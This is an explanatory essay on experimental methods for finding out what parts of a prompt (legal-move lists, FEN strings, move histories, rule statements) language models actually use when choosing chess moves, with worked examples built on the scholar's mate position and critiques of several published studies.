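A list of legal moves reveals a considerable amount about the position, even in coordinate notation. In the scholar's mate position, the 43 moves start from 12 different squares, which reveals the location of 12 of White's 16 pieces and pawns. (The two rooks, the bishop on c1 and the pawn on e4 can't move.) The list also reveals some of Black's position. The queen can go from h5 to f7 but no further along that diagonal, so there must be something to capture on f7. Similar reasoning shows that there are black pieces or pawns on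 e5 and h7. The bishop's moves include c4f7, so the bishop protects the queen after Qxf7. But nothing in the list shows where the black king is, so a model with only the list couldn't establish that Qxf7 is mate.

A model can use the list of legal moves to restrict its choices without understanding the position. If it picked from the list at random, it would never play an illegal move, and in *LLM Chess* it would never forfeit a game. This might explain much of Grok 3 Mini's fall. But the model still has to follow the list, and Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues found that models sometimes played moves that weren't on a list they had just requested.

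A prompt can more strongly restrict the model to a list of legal moves without changing the list. Junkin and Nathanson tried six prompts on a model without further training, all of which included the legal moves. The best results came from prompts that called the model a chess grandmaster and told it to choose only from the list. The grandmaster phrase and the restriction both varied between prompts, so we can't tell how much the restriction contributed.

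An experimenter can separate the two jobs with a third condition, in which the prompt has no list but the harness discards illegal moves. The total cost of removing the list then splits into two parts:

cost of losing the restriction = quality(no list, illegal moves discarded) − quality(no list)

cost of losing the content = quality(list) − quality(no list, illegal moves discarded)

In this invented example, the measure of quality is the probability of playing Qxf7. With the list of legal moves in the prompt, the model plays Qxf7 with probability 0.70. Without the list, that probability drops to 0.30, and illegal moves have a combined probability of 0.40. Discarding the illegal moves leaves 0.60, so the probability of Qxf7 rises to 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. Of the original drop of 0.40, 0.20 therefore comes from losing the restriction to legal moves, and the other 0.20 comes from losing the information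 in the list.

An experimenter who can't see the model's probabilities can run the same prompt in fresh conversations until the model produces a legal move. This gives the same distribution. Retrying within one conversation doesn't, because the failed attempt is then part of the prompt and may change the model's reasoning.

The second part of the performance loss could still have several causes. A list of moves may help because it shows where the pieces are, because it includes a move the model would not otherwise have considered, or because its notation marks checks and mates. Writing the list in coordinate notation, which doesn't mark checks or mates, rules out the last explanation.

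### Training without the information

The experiments so far remove information from the prompt of a model that is already trained, which measures what that particular model uses. Training one model with the information and another without it measures whether a model can learn the task without it. The two results can disagree, because a model may rely on a list in the prompt that the task doesn't require.

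*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* describes training-time comparisons with two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The training used reinforcement learning on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. For each position, the model wrote its reasoning and a move, and a separate chess network rewarded the move according to the move's estimated chance of winning. The test used 10,000 other puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the model found the entire sequence of moves.

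When the prompt included the FEN and a list of legal moves, the models trained by Hwang, Lee and colleagues levelled off at solving about 25 to 30% of the puzzles. Without the list, neither model learned anything meaningful. The researchers take this as evidence that the models know little about chess to begin with.

Another possible explanation is the training method. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model that rarely produces a legal move has very few successes to learn from. The list might be essential at the start of training and much less important later. Deleting it from the trained models' prompts would help settle this, but each model was tested with the same prompt format it was trained on.

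The notation of the list is a further complication. The main experiments used standard algebraic notation, and the printed examples include the signs for check and mate. In one example, the list contains Qg7#, which the model chose after a paragraph of reasoning that makes little sense. Puzzles often end in mate, so the list must sometimes have revealed part of the solution. Performance dropped substantially when the experimenters switched to coordinate notation. They suspect that the models had less exposure to this notation. But if the list changed notation along with the answers, the models also lost the check and mate signs that pointed to the solution.

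Giving the models FEN, PGN or both made almost no difference. This is surprising because Junkin and Nathanson found that a model fine-tuned on FEN clearly outperformed one trained on move histories. It is also surprising because the original models were very poor at following a game. Given a FEN and one to five further moves, both had 0.0% accuracy in writing the resulting FEN, so it seems unlikely that they worked out the board from a whole game in PGN. If the legal-move list stayed in the prompt for this comparison, as it did in the standard setup, the models may have relied mainly on the list and made little use of either board description.

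*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) tested the effect of shortening the move history on small models trained from scratch on move sequences, with no other description of the board. The standard version of the model could attend to every earlier move, while the restricted version could attend only to the 50 most recent tokens. Each move normally takes two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination, so 50 tokens cover about 25 moves, counting both players' moves. The test positions came after 51 to 100 moves.

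The test gave the model the starting square of the next move and checked whether it predicted a legal destination:

| Games in training | Full history | Last 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 69.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 95.8% |

The restriction hurt performance in all three cases. The models needed the history to find the pieces, since a rook that moved early in the game might not appear in the last 25 moves. In the bottom row, all five figures reported for the restricted model are identical to those for another architecture, the Performer, which may be a copying error.

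The restriction was also milder than deleting the early moves would have been. The models had 12 layers, and in each layer every position could look back 50 tokens, so information from an early move could pass forward in stages across the layers. This can't happen when the prompt contains only the last 25 moves, because the earlier moves are not in the input.

The same paper shows that information can matter during training but not afterwards. In another version of the experiment, some moves in the training games were labelled with the type of piece, but the test prompts had no labels. With 15,000 training games, the labels raised the share of legal predictions from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 200,000 games the benefit disappeared, and accuracy was slightly lower with the labels, at 97.0% against 97.7%. Removing information from the test prompts could not have revealed how much the labels helped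 the model trained on 15,000 games.

### Newer models

*LLM Chess* tested the removal of information from the prompt on models that are now well out of date. The best model in its main experiments scored only slightly above the average chess.com player. In September 2025, Saplin added a note to *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that newer models such as GPT-5 could already beat an average player on the site. A model that can follow the board reliably should have less need for a list of legal moves, so Grok 3 Mini's large drop in performance without one is a poor guide to how current models would respond.

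*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* tests two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it removes the rules from the prompt instead of the board. Atomic chess looks the same as ordinary chess when written down, but a capture also destroys the pieces around it. The test has 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Even with the rules in the prompt, the models' average loss in winning chances was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large as under ordinary rules in the same positions. Performance collapsed when the prompt didn't state the rules.

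The collapse shows that both models were using the rule statement, despite how much ordinary chess they had seen in training. It was this large partly because of how the positions were chosen. In each one, the best move in ordinary chess is a blunder under the altered rules, so a model that falls back on ordinary chess blunders whenever it finds that move. A stronger chess player's performance can therefore drop more when the rule statement is deleted.

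## Replacing information in the board description

An experimenter who deletes the whole FEN line can only check whether the model's play changes or gets worse. Replacing the line with a different position's FEN lets the experimenter check for a specific change, because a model that uses the FEN should switch to the new position's best move.

Deleting a single piece also counts as substitution, because the FEN then states that its square is empty. In the scholar's mate position, removing the bishop turns the fourth rank from `2B1P3` into `4P3`. (Simply striking out the `B` leaves `21P3`, which covers only seven squares.)

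Emptying a square can help the side that loses the piece. For example, if someone deletes Black's queen from d8, Qxf7 is no longer mate, because the king can escape to d8.

### Edits to one position

Here is the running example with the main kinds of edit:

| Edit | FEN | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| None | `r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4` | Qxf7# |
| Decisive: 3. Bb5 instead of 3. Bc4 | `r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/1B2p2Q/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4` | A queen retreat, such as Qf3 or Qe2 |
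| Neutral: 2...d6 instead of 2...Nc6 | `rnbqkb1r/ppp2ppp/3p1n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 2 4` | Qxf7# |
| Changed side to move | As in the first row, but with `b` for `w` | Nxh5, taking the queen |
| Colour-swapped | `rnb1k1nr/pppp1ppp/8/2b1p3/4P2q/2N2N2/PPPP1PPP/R1BQKB1R b KQkq - 4 4` | Qxf2# |
| Mirrored left to right | `r1bkqb1r/ppp1pppp/2n2n2/Q2p4/3P1B2/8/PPP1PPPP/RN1K1BNR w - - 4 4` | Qxc7# |
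| Unrelated board | `rnbqkbnr/ppp2ppp/4p3/3p4/2PP4/8/PP2PPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 3` | A developing move, such as Nc3 |

An experimenter can also keep the position and change the notation, for instance by replacing the FEN with a list of pieces in prose. The best move is then still Qxf7. (As the *LLM Chess* scores suggest, the notation can still affect how well a model plays.)

Substituting an unrelated board is the crudest test. If the model still answers Qxf7, which is illegal on that board, it is ignoring the FEN. If it answers sensibly, it is using the FEN, but the test can't show which part, since nearly everything has changed at once. Changing the side to move is the opposite extreme, altering only one letter.

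When the prompt contains both a FEN and a move history, the same edit has to go into both. Editing only one is a different experiment, because the two then contradict each other.

### Decisive and neutral edits

A decisive edit changes which move is best, as checked by an engine. With the bishop on b5, nothing protects the queen on f7, so after Qxf7+ the king captures it and White loses a queen for a pawn. White still has to move the queen somewhere else, because the knight on f6 is attacking it.

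A neutral edit is a change of similar size that leaves the best move the same. For example, Qxf7 is still mate after 2...d6. The king cannot escape to d7, which the pawn has left empty, because the queen on f7 covers that square along the rank.

It is hard to make the edits similar in size. The bishop edit changes two squares, while the d6 edit changes four squares and the half-move clock. Playing 2...Na6 instead would change only two squares and leave both counters alone. But the knight on c6 defends the pawn on e5 and a knight on a6 doesn't, so Qxe5+ would turn from a blunder into a safe capture. A model that misses the mate might change its move for that reason. After 2...d6, the pawn on d6 defends e5, so Qxe5+ still loses the queen.

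In a prompt that contains only a FEN, the tightest control is to move the bishop one square, from c4 to b3. It still protects f7 from there, so Qxf7 is still mate. White couldn't have reached this position by move four, so the move number needs adjusting, and changing a single move in a game history wouldn't produce the same edit. A model that plays Qxf7 with the bishop on c4 or b3, but not on b5, is responding to something close to whether the bishop protects f7.

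Running an engine on every edit is worthwhile, even those that look harmless. 2...Qe7 is about as small a change as 2...d6, but it lets the black queen defend f7 and recapture there.

Suppose a model plays Qxf7 in the original position. Its answers after the two edits in the table could fall into several patterns:

| After 3. Bb5 | After 2...d6 | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Queen retreat | Qxf7 | The move depends on the bishop's position, probably because the bishop protects f7 |
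| Qxf7 | Qxf7 | The move doesn't depend on the bishop. The model may be playing Qxf7 from memory of the opening, or it may read the board correctly and fail to check whether the queen is safe |
| Qxe5+, which loses the queen | Qxf7 | The bishop's position affects the move, but the model can't find a good alternative |
| Some other move | Some other move | The model may react to any change at all, recognize only the exact original position, or vary from run to run |
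| Qxf7 | Some other move | Hard to explain by the rules of chess. Repeat runs would show whether it is noise |

A model that repeats a memorized opening plays Qxf7 in every row where the queen can reach f7. That move is correct in the original position and after the neutral edit, so only the model's wrong answer after the decisive edit shows that it is relying on memory.

If a model doesn't find Qxf7 in the original position, these edits say little about its reasons for playing Qxf7, and the experimenter needs an easier position. And a single position is never enough. Over many positions, the useful number is the difference between two flip rates:

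specific response = flip rate after decisive edits − flip rate after neutral edits

Suppose Model A changes its move after 90% of decisive edits and 85% of neutral ones, while Model B does so after 60% and 10%, respectively. The specific response, which is the difference between the two rates, is 5 percentage points for Model A and 50 for Model B. Reporting only the decisive edits would make Model A look more sensitive. Counting how often the model switches to the new best move also helps, since a model can change its move for the right reason and still choose badly.

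### Shifting a king or a pawn

The test with shifted kings and pawns that Parfenova published in September 2026 is about the closest thing in print to a decisive-edit experiment on a general-purpose language model. It used Mistral-7B, a small open model, on endgame puzzles, and the flip rate was 96% for the written move and 100% for the most probable one. (The exact figure for the written move is 0.959. A second model also tried to guess the move from the explanation, and its guess changed in 0.816 of cases. Both fractions fit a total of 49 edited positions, or about two per puzzle.)

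The explanations changed too. Parfenova compared their wording before and after with a standard Python text-matching function, which gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. The average was 0.203, which she takes to mean that the wording usually changes but some stock phrases and strategic templates persist.

Parfenova wanted to find out whether the model responds to a small change in the position or repeats a generic story. The 96% isn't strong evidence that the model uses the board, because Parfenova reports no neutral edits, no repeat runs of the unaltered prompt and no engine check of which edits changed the solution.

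Some of the flips may have been unavoidable. In coordinate notation, a king move from d5 to e4 is `d5e4`. If the experimenter has shifted the king to c5, the model can't legally give the same answer, whatever it understands about the position. Kings and pawns make a large share of the moves in endgames, so this could account for much of the flip rate. A better measure would exclude moves by the shifted piece.

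Repeat runs matter less for the most probable move because it comes directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling, so the same prompt should give the same result. The 100% therefore reflects a real response to the changed text, but there is no evidence that the response has anything to do with chess. Models of this size ranked the correct move first in only about a fifth of Parfenova's puzzles, even when choosing from a filtered list, and a model with such weak preferences might change its top move after almost any edit.

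The similarity score also lacks a baseline. Two explanations of the same unaltered position, sampled separately, might score 0.6 or 0.25. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the drop to 0.203 came from the edit.

### Removing pieces to explain a move

Researchers edited board positions to explain chess engines' moves before they used the technique on language models. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) remove one piece at a time and score how much each piece contributed to the engine's choice. Their method, SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"), has two terms that address two ways a simple removal test misleads.

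An engine gives each legal move m a value Q(m). SARFA turns the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(m) = exp(Q(m)) / sum of exp(Q) over all legal moves

*Specificity* is the drop in the share of the chosen move when the piece disappears:

Δp = P(chosen move, original board) − P(chosen move, edited board)

The method uses shares because many removals change the value of every move. Removing an idle enemy rook, for example, makes nearly every move worth about five pawns more. Measuring only the value of the chosen move would therefore make that rook seem important. But adding the same amount to every Q leaves every share unchanged, so Δp stays near zero.

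*Relevance* deals with removals that disturb the rest of the position. The share of the chosen move may fall because some unrelated move has suddenly become excellent. SARFA therefore sets the chosen move aside, recalculates the shares of the others, and measures how far those shares shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when nothing has changed:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is high only if both are high:

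score = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

Suppose that removing a piece lowers the share of the chosen move from 0.70 to 0.10, so Δp is 0.60. If the other moves keep roughly their old proportions, with D = 0.25, then K is 0.80 and the score is about 0.69. If the removal upsets everything, with D = 4, then K is 0.20 and the score falls to 0.30. (These numbers are invented.)

The same formula would work on a language model, with the model's move probabilities in place of P. But removing a piece still substitutes an empty square for it, and the resulting board may hardly ever occur in a game. The method also misses pieces that back each other up. If the running example had a white knight on g5, both the knight and the bishop would protect f7. Qxf7 would still be mate after removing either one, so both would get a score near zero, although White needs one of them. Removing them together would reveal this.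 Kings can't be removed at all, although in many positions a king is the piece that matters most.

### Positions that should get the same answer

Mirroring the board or swapping its colours is the opposite of a decisive edit, because it changes much of the text but should change the answer only in a way the experimenter can predict. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran the largest test of this kind on general-purpose models. They asked six models for a score in centipawns rather than a move, so the results show how the models evaluate positions and are only indirect evidence of how they play.

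Each test used 500 pairs of positions. The colour swap exchanged the colours of the pieces, flipped the board from top to bottom and gave the move to the other side. A score from White's point of view should then keep its size and change its sign. The mirror swapped the a-file with the h-file, the b-file with the g-file and so on. The rotation turned the board 180 degrees without changing the colours. This is a fair test only in positions without pawns, because pawns move in one direction. The last test replaced the FEN with a prose description that listed every piece and all the other FEN fields.

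Hu and colleagues used a generous standard, counting a pair as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight or bishop.

| Model | Colour swap | Mirror | Rotation | FEN and prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.8% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |
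| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 10.6% | 54.2% |

All percentages are out of 500 pairs, so a missing answer counts against the model. This is a little unfair to Kimi, which lost several hundred calls to rate limits.

In one colour-swap failure, Stockfish scored the original position at −447, a large advantage for Black, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450. The swap gave White the advantage, but Claude gave −450 again. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and then +150, which was further from Stockfish's score on the original position but consistent across the swap.

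The rotation results are the most informative because the models gave reasons for many of their wrong answers. They declined to score rotated positions 1,367 times, against 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of those refusals they called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 they claimed that one side had more than one king. Every position was legal and had one king of each colour, so these errors must have started when the models read the string, before they evaluated the position. A FEN string normally begins with Black's back rank, but in 444 of the 500 rotated positions the white king stood on the seventh or eighth rank. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models are fitted to the usual form of FEN strings and have trouble with valid strings that look unusual.

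Rotation may not be the only cause of the poor results. The researchers made these positions by playing random moves and then deleting every pawn, so the boards were strange even before being rotated.

The stronger models' nearly perfect agreement between FEN and prose is less reassuring than it looks because this test used much easier positions. They came from the first 8 to 20 half-moves of real games, where neither side is usually far ahead, and two scores near zero easily agree to within 300 centipawns. The models' scores were also closest to Stockfish's on this set.

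A model that answered 0 for every position would pass all four tests every time, so tests of this kind also need decisive edits. Hu and colleagues have a similar set of pairs, in which one random legal move changes the FEN only slightly but changes Stockfish's score by at least 80 centipawns. They compare the size of the change in the model's score with the size of the change in Stockfish's. The average mismatch ran from 298 centipawns for GPT-5.1 to 767 for Grok. A model that gave both positions the same score would have a mismatch equal to the average change in Stockfish's score. That average is the baseline these results should be compared with, but it's missing from the paper's tables. The measure also ignores direction, so a model that moved its score the wrong way by the right amount would have no mismatch.

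Other details weaken the comparison. In 349 of the mirrored pairs, the original position had castling rights that the mirrored one couldn't have, so the two weren't exactly equivalent, although the researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish scored about equally. They also ran each prompt only once, using the setting meant to remove randomness, and they point out that a single run can't separate the effect of the edit from variation between calls. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to models that work through the board in writing.

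Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions and told them to refuse to score them. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 96% of them and DeepSeek Chat only 44%. A model may not flag a mistake made while editing a FEN, so experimenters should check every edited string with a chess library.

The equivalent test for moves is easy to build. The experimenter transforms the answer along with the board, so `h5f7` becomes `h4f2` after a colour swap and `a5c7` after left-right mirroring. A model that finds mate on f7 but not on f2 or c7 is probably relying on the position being familiar.

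### Swapping the knights and bishops

An experimenter can also change the rules or the starting position. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) with models that are now very old, including the first version of GPT-4. They gave each model a short opening and asked whether the moves were legal, then asked again after telling it that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares.

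In the running example, 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 is legal in ordinary chess but illegal after the swap, because Black's knights start on c8 and f8 and neither can reach c6 in one move. The text of the moves is identical, so a model that judges them by how familiar they look will call them legal both times.

But a model might also misjudge the moves because it didn't take in the instruction that the knights and bishops were swapped. Wu and colleagues used a comprehension check to test for this, giving the same instruction and asking only where those pieces start. A model that passes the check but misjudges the moves has registered the changed position and failed to apply it. If it fails the check, its wrong answer about the moves is much harder to interpret.

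The researchers ran similar pairs of tests on 11 tasks, from arithmetic in base 9 to guitar chords in unusual tunings. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks but still did substantially worse under the changed conditions. The models did better than chance on most tasks, so they weren't simply reciting. The researchers describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

The models also did better on more common versions of a task. In arithmetic, they were better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. The swapped starting position is one of the 960 setups in the variant Chess960, so the models may have seen some games that began from it.

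The playing strength of these models is only of historical interest, but the comprehension check is still useful for board edits. When a model plays Qxf7 with the bishop on b5, an experimenter could give it the same FEN in a separate conversation and ask which white pieces attack f7. If it names only the queen, it can read the edited board but didn't use what it read when choosing the move. If it also names a bishop on c4, it misread the board. The conversation should be separate because asking the question before the move might prompt the model to check the board.

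### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

The neutral edits above can also turn a well-known position into a rare one. Thousands of people have played and written about scholar's mate, but far fewer have played or written about the version with a knight on a6. If a model plays worse after a neutral edit, it may be because the model can no longer recall the position.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* measures how much familiarity with a position helps a language model choose a move. The researchers built three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The near-familiar positions result from ten random legal moves by each side and don't occur in the database. For the unfamiliar positions, a program put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.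 The prompt described the position only with a FEN and asked for the best move.

| Model (lowest reasoning setting) | Measure | Familiar | Near-familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average centipawn loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average centipawn loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

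The averages count each illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, which explains much but not all of the increase. Without illegal moves, Gemini's average loss is about 12 centipawns in familiar positions, 136 in near-familiar ones and 439 in unfamiliar ones.

Claude's 72% illegal-move rate on unfamiliar positions is inflated. In 200 of its 500 replies to those positions, Claude started reasoning in prose, against the instructions, and hit the researchers' 1,024-token limit. Excluding those replies, the rate was 54%.

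Reasoning helped a great deal but did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions. At a moderate reasoning setting, GPT-5 lost 12 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 299 in unfamiliar ones, and it used about five times as many tokens on the unfamiliar ones. Its loss was about 25 times as high in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones, compared with about 16 times with minimal reasoning, because reasoning reduced the loss in familiar positions by a larger proportion.

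The researchers conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns, and they consider the illegal moves their best evidence. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them shouldn't break them more often on a strange board. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a player can more easily overlook a check or a pinned piece on a random board, where lines are open everywhere. In the familiar openings, many pieces are still on their starting squares and the side to move is seldom in check. In one example, White was in check, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed moves that ignored it.

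The study compares different positions without editing any, so familiarity, difficulty and the number of open lines all change together. The researchers call the design observational for this reason. They partly correct for difficulty by comparing each model with a player who picks legal moves at random. On unfamiliar positions, the GPT models without reasoning did no better than that player, even with their illegal moves excluded.

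A colour swap would separate familiarity from difficulty much more cleanly. The swapped position is exactly as hard as the original, with the same number of legal moves and the same tactics, but it's usually much rarer. In the running example, White reaches the swapped position only by wasting a move, as in 1. e3 e5 2. e4 Qh4 3. Nc3 Bc5 4. Nf3 Qxf2#. If a model plays well in famous opening positions but worse in their colour-swapped versions, difficulty can't explain the gap. Hu and colleagues' colour-swap test doesn't answer this question, because they started from randomly played positions that no model is likely to have memorized.

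## When two parts of the prompt say the same thing

The Game Arena prompt describes the board twice, as a FEN and as a list of moves, because some models read one format much better than the other. If an experimenter deletes the FEN and the model plays just as well, the model may have been using the FEN when it was present and switched to the move list once it was gone. The result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the FEN.

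Replaying the moves gives the FEN, but a FEN doesn't show which moves led to it. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, the model is given only the moves and has to reconstruct the whole position, including castling rights and both counters. *RetroChessBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out which events could have happened before a given position and which must have.

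Deleting the FEN from a prompt that contains the full move history removes no information about the game, but the model then has to derive the current position from the moves.

### Two sufficient causes

Philosophers of causation have a similar standard puzzle, called overdetermination. Two marksmen fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. If either marksman had missed, the victim would still have died. By the obvious test for a cause, which is whether the effect would have happened without it, neither shot caused the death.

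In a related case, called pre-emption, the second marksman fires only if the first one misses. The first marksman alone kills the victim, but the obvious test, whether the victim would have survived without his shot, again fails to identify him as the cause, because the second marksman would have killed the victim instead.

A model that plays Qxf7 from the scholar's mate prompt might combine the FEN and the move list, or it might read only the FEN and replay the moves when there is no FEN. Either way, it still plays Qxf7 with either description missing, so deleting one at a time doesn't show which it does.

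A common fix is to remove the other candidate cause before testing the one of interest. For a prompt, this means deleting the history and comparing play with and without the FEN. The comparison shows how the FEN can affect play by itself, but not how it affected play when the history was also there.

### Four prompts instead of two

The minimum experiment therefore has four conditions. Here are invented legal-move rates for one model on one set of positions:

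| Prompt contains | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| FEN and history | 90% |
| FEN alone | 88% |
| History alone | 85% |
| Neither | 20% |

(A model with no board at all still gets some moves right by guessing. Nf3 is legal in a great many openings.)

Deleting the history from the full prompt lowers the score by 2 points, and deleting the FEN lowers it by 5. Deleting both lowers it by 70, ten times the 7 points expected from adding the two separate losses.

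People often want one number per part of the prompt, and the usual way to get it is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It was designed to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine building the prompt up from nothing, record how much each part adds when it arrives, and average over every order of arrival. With two parts there are only two orders:

FEN = ½ × [(88 − 20) + (90 − 85)] = ½ × (68 + 5) = 36.5

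history = ½ × [(85 − 20) + (90 − 88)] = ½ × (65 + 2) = 33.5

The two values add up to 70, the full difference between the complete prompt and the empty one. The method is attractive mainly because no part of that difference is left out or counted twice.

But the FEN never adds anything close to 36.5 points. It adds 68 points without the history and 5 with it. Someone who took 36.5 as the effect of deleting the FEN while keeping the history would expect the legal-move rate to fall to 53.5%, but it falls to 85%.

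Very different models can also have the same Shapley values. All three rows here give 36.5 and 33.5:

| | Neither | FEN alone | History alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one will do | 20 | 88 | 85 | 90 | −63 |
| Each adds its own share | 20 | 56.5 | 53.5 | 90 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 20 | 23 | 20 | 90 | +67 |

The last column recovers what the averaging hides:

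interaction = both − FEN alone − history alone + neither

A large negative interaction means that either part can substitute for the other, and a large positive one means that the parts work only together. With only two parts, it's simpler to report the rate for each of the four combinations. Shapley values are more useful with five or six parts, where there are 32 or 64 combinations to summarize, but the interactions between parts still need to be reported.

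The four rates are averages over positions. If the set has 100 positions and the model answers each prompt once, the FEN alone gives a legal move in 88 and the history alone in 85, so either description is enough by itself in at least 73 positions and at most 85. In the rest, the model may depend heavily on one description. The 2 points gained by adding the history to the FEN could mean that the model's move became legal in two positions, or that it became legal in ten and illegal in eight. Recording the four results separately for each position requires no extra runs and shows how many positions depend on one description and how many changed when the history was added.

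### Half of the experiment, on real models

Liu and colleagues come closest to this design with general-purpose models. They gave each model the same 1,000 positions in modes with a FEN (and normally the last ten moves) and in the blindfold mode, which has only the game history. These results are from the version without a legal-move list:

| Model | Legal, with FEN | Legal, history only | Top-three move, with FEN | Top-three move, history only |
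|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |

The move history is clearly a poor substitute for the FEN with DeepSeek-R1, but a decent one with o3. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. The comparison doesn't include a prompt with both the FEN and the full history, or one with neither, so the interaction between them can't be calculated.

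GPT-4.1's nearly equal legal-move rates probably don't show that the two parts of the prompt are redundant. When Liu and colleagues read the blindfold replies, they found that GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation. In one reply, it picked the piece that had most recently landed on h3 and moved it to e6. A piece that has just moved can often move again, so a model that does this will produce many legal moves without tracking the other pieces. GPT-4.1's share of top-three moves fell by nine points, which fits that explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, seemed to reconstruct the board properly.

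A prompt with neither description wouldn't detect this shortcut, because it has no last move to continue from. A better control would be a prompt with only the last move or two. If the model does as well with that as with the whole game, it isn't using the full history to work out where the pieces are.

The length of the move history also matters. The positions came after 47 turns of conversation on average, and the reasoning models' illegal moves tended to come after longer conversations than their legal ones. A history of six half-moves, like the one in the running example, may be a perfect substitute for a FEN, while a history of ninety may be useless as one. Pooling short and long games would give an intermediate estimate of the interaction that holds for neither.

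### Making the descriptions disagree

Another approach is to leave both descriptions in the prompt and make them contradict each other. The FEN gives one position and the move history gives another. The best move differs between them, so the model's answer shows which description it followed.

Choosing the positions takes some care. Each best move should be legal on the other board, or a model that checks legality against one description might reject a move it took from the other. It should also be clearly bad there. This pair works:

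| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6 | 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Na6 3. Bb5 Nf6 |
| Piece placement | `r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR` | `r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/n4n2/1B2p2Q/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR` |
| Qxf7 | Checkmate | Loses the queen to the king |
| Qxe5+ | Loses the queen to the knight on c6 | Wins a pawn safely |

The other five FEN fields are identical. If the prompt has the FEN of board A and the move history of board B, Qxf7 means the model followed the FEN, and Qxe5+ means it followed the history.

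Half of the prompts should swap which board the FEN shows and which the history shows, because Scholar's mate is so famous that a model may favour Qxf7 whichever description it comes from. As an invented example, suppose the model plays Qxf7 80% of the time when the FEN shows board A and 60% of the time when the history does, and plays Qxe5+ otherwise. The first half alone would suggest that it follows the FEN 80% of the time. In the other half it follows the FEN only 40% of the time, so the average is 60%, and much of the apparent preference for the FEN was a preference for the mate. The prompts should also vary the order of the two descriptions, in case the model follows whichever it read last. Before any of this, the test should check that the model can find each move from each description alone, since a model that can't replay a game will appear to prefer the FEN.

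No published experiment seems to have run this test on a chess-playing language model. The closest are the swapped knights and bishops of Wu and colleagues and the atomic chess positions described earlier, but those make the prompt conflict with what the model learned in training, rather than making two parts of the prompt conflict with each other. Outside chess, question-answering researchers have put contradictory passages into prompts to see which one the answer follows. Their results probably don't carry over well to chess, because a passage usually states its answer outright, whereas a model has to work out the best move from either description, and this may be much harder with one than with the other.

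A serious weakness of this test is that the model may detect the mismatch. A reasoning model that replays the moves will find that the resulting board doesn't match the FEN, and will have to choose between them. It might choose the FEN as more official, or the moves because a full game is harder to get wrong. An ordinary prompt never requires this choice. Reading the written reasoning helps to identify these cases, but discarding them leaves only the positions where the model didn't check carefully. Some cases can also be missed, because a model can react to a mismatch without mentioning it.

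Even a model that doesn't detect anything unusual may behave differently when the descriptions agree than when they conflict. For example, a model might take its move from the FEN and use the history to confirm it. Both contribute when the descriptions agree, but when they conflict, the confirmation fails and whatever the model does next is a response to that failure. A model that follows the FEN in 60% of conflicts therefore doesn't necessarily rely on it for 60% of its decision when the descriptions agree.

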